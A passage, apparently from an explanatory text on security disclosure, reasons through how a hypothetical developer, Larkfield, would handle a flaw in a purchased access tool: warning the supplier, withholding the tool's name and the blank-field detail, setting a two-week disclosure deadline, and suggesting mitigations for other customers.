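Now suppose Larkfield bought the access tool and two other developers use it. Larkfield can no longer publish the detail about the blank field as soon as it finishes its own repair, because the others might still be exposed. Mozilla tells CAs to consider the possible effect on the rest of their industry when judging how serious a problem is. By that standard, a lapse that was minor when it affected only Larkfield becomes serious.

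Larkfield should warn the supplier on the day it finds the cause. Larkfield may not know the other customers, but the supplier does, and the regulator can make sure the supplier contacts them. Larkfield can still publish an account of its own lapse on time, including the 40 days, the missed review and the result of the log search. It should leave out both the blank field and the tool's name, because an attacker who knew the name could search job advertisements for other developers that use the tool.

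It also needs a fixed date for publishing the rest. Otherwise a slow supplier could keep the flaw secret indefinitely, and customers who never received the warning would remain exposed. Security researchers often give a supplier several months to repair software, but two weeks should be enough here. The other developers can protect themselves without waiting for a repair, by entering an end date in every contractor's record and restricting who can delete it.
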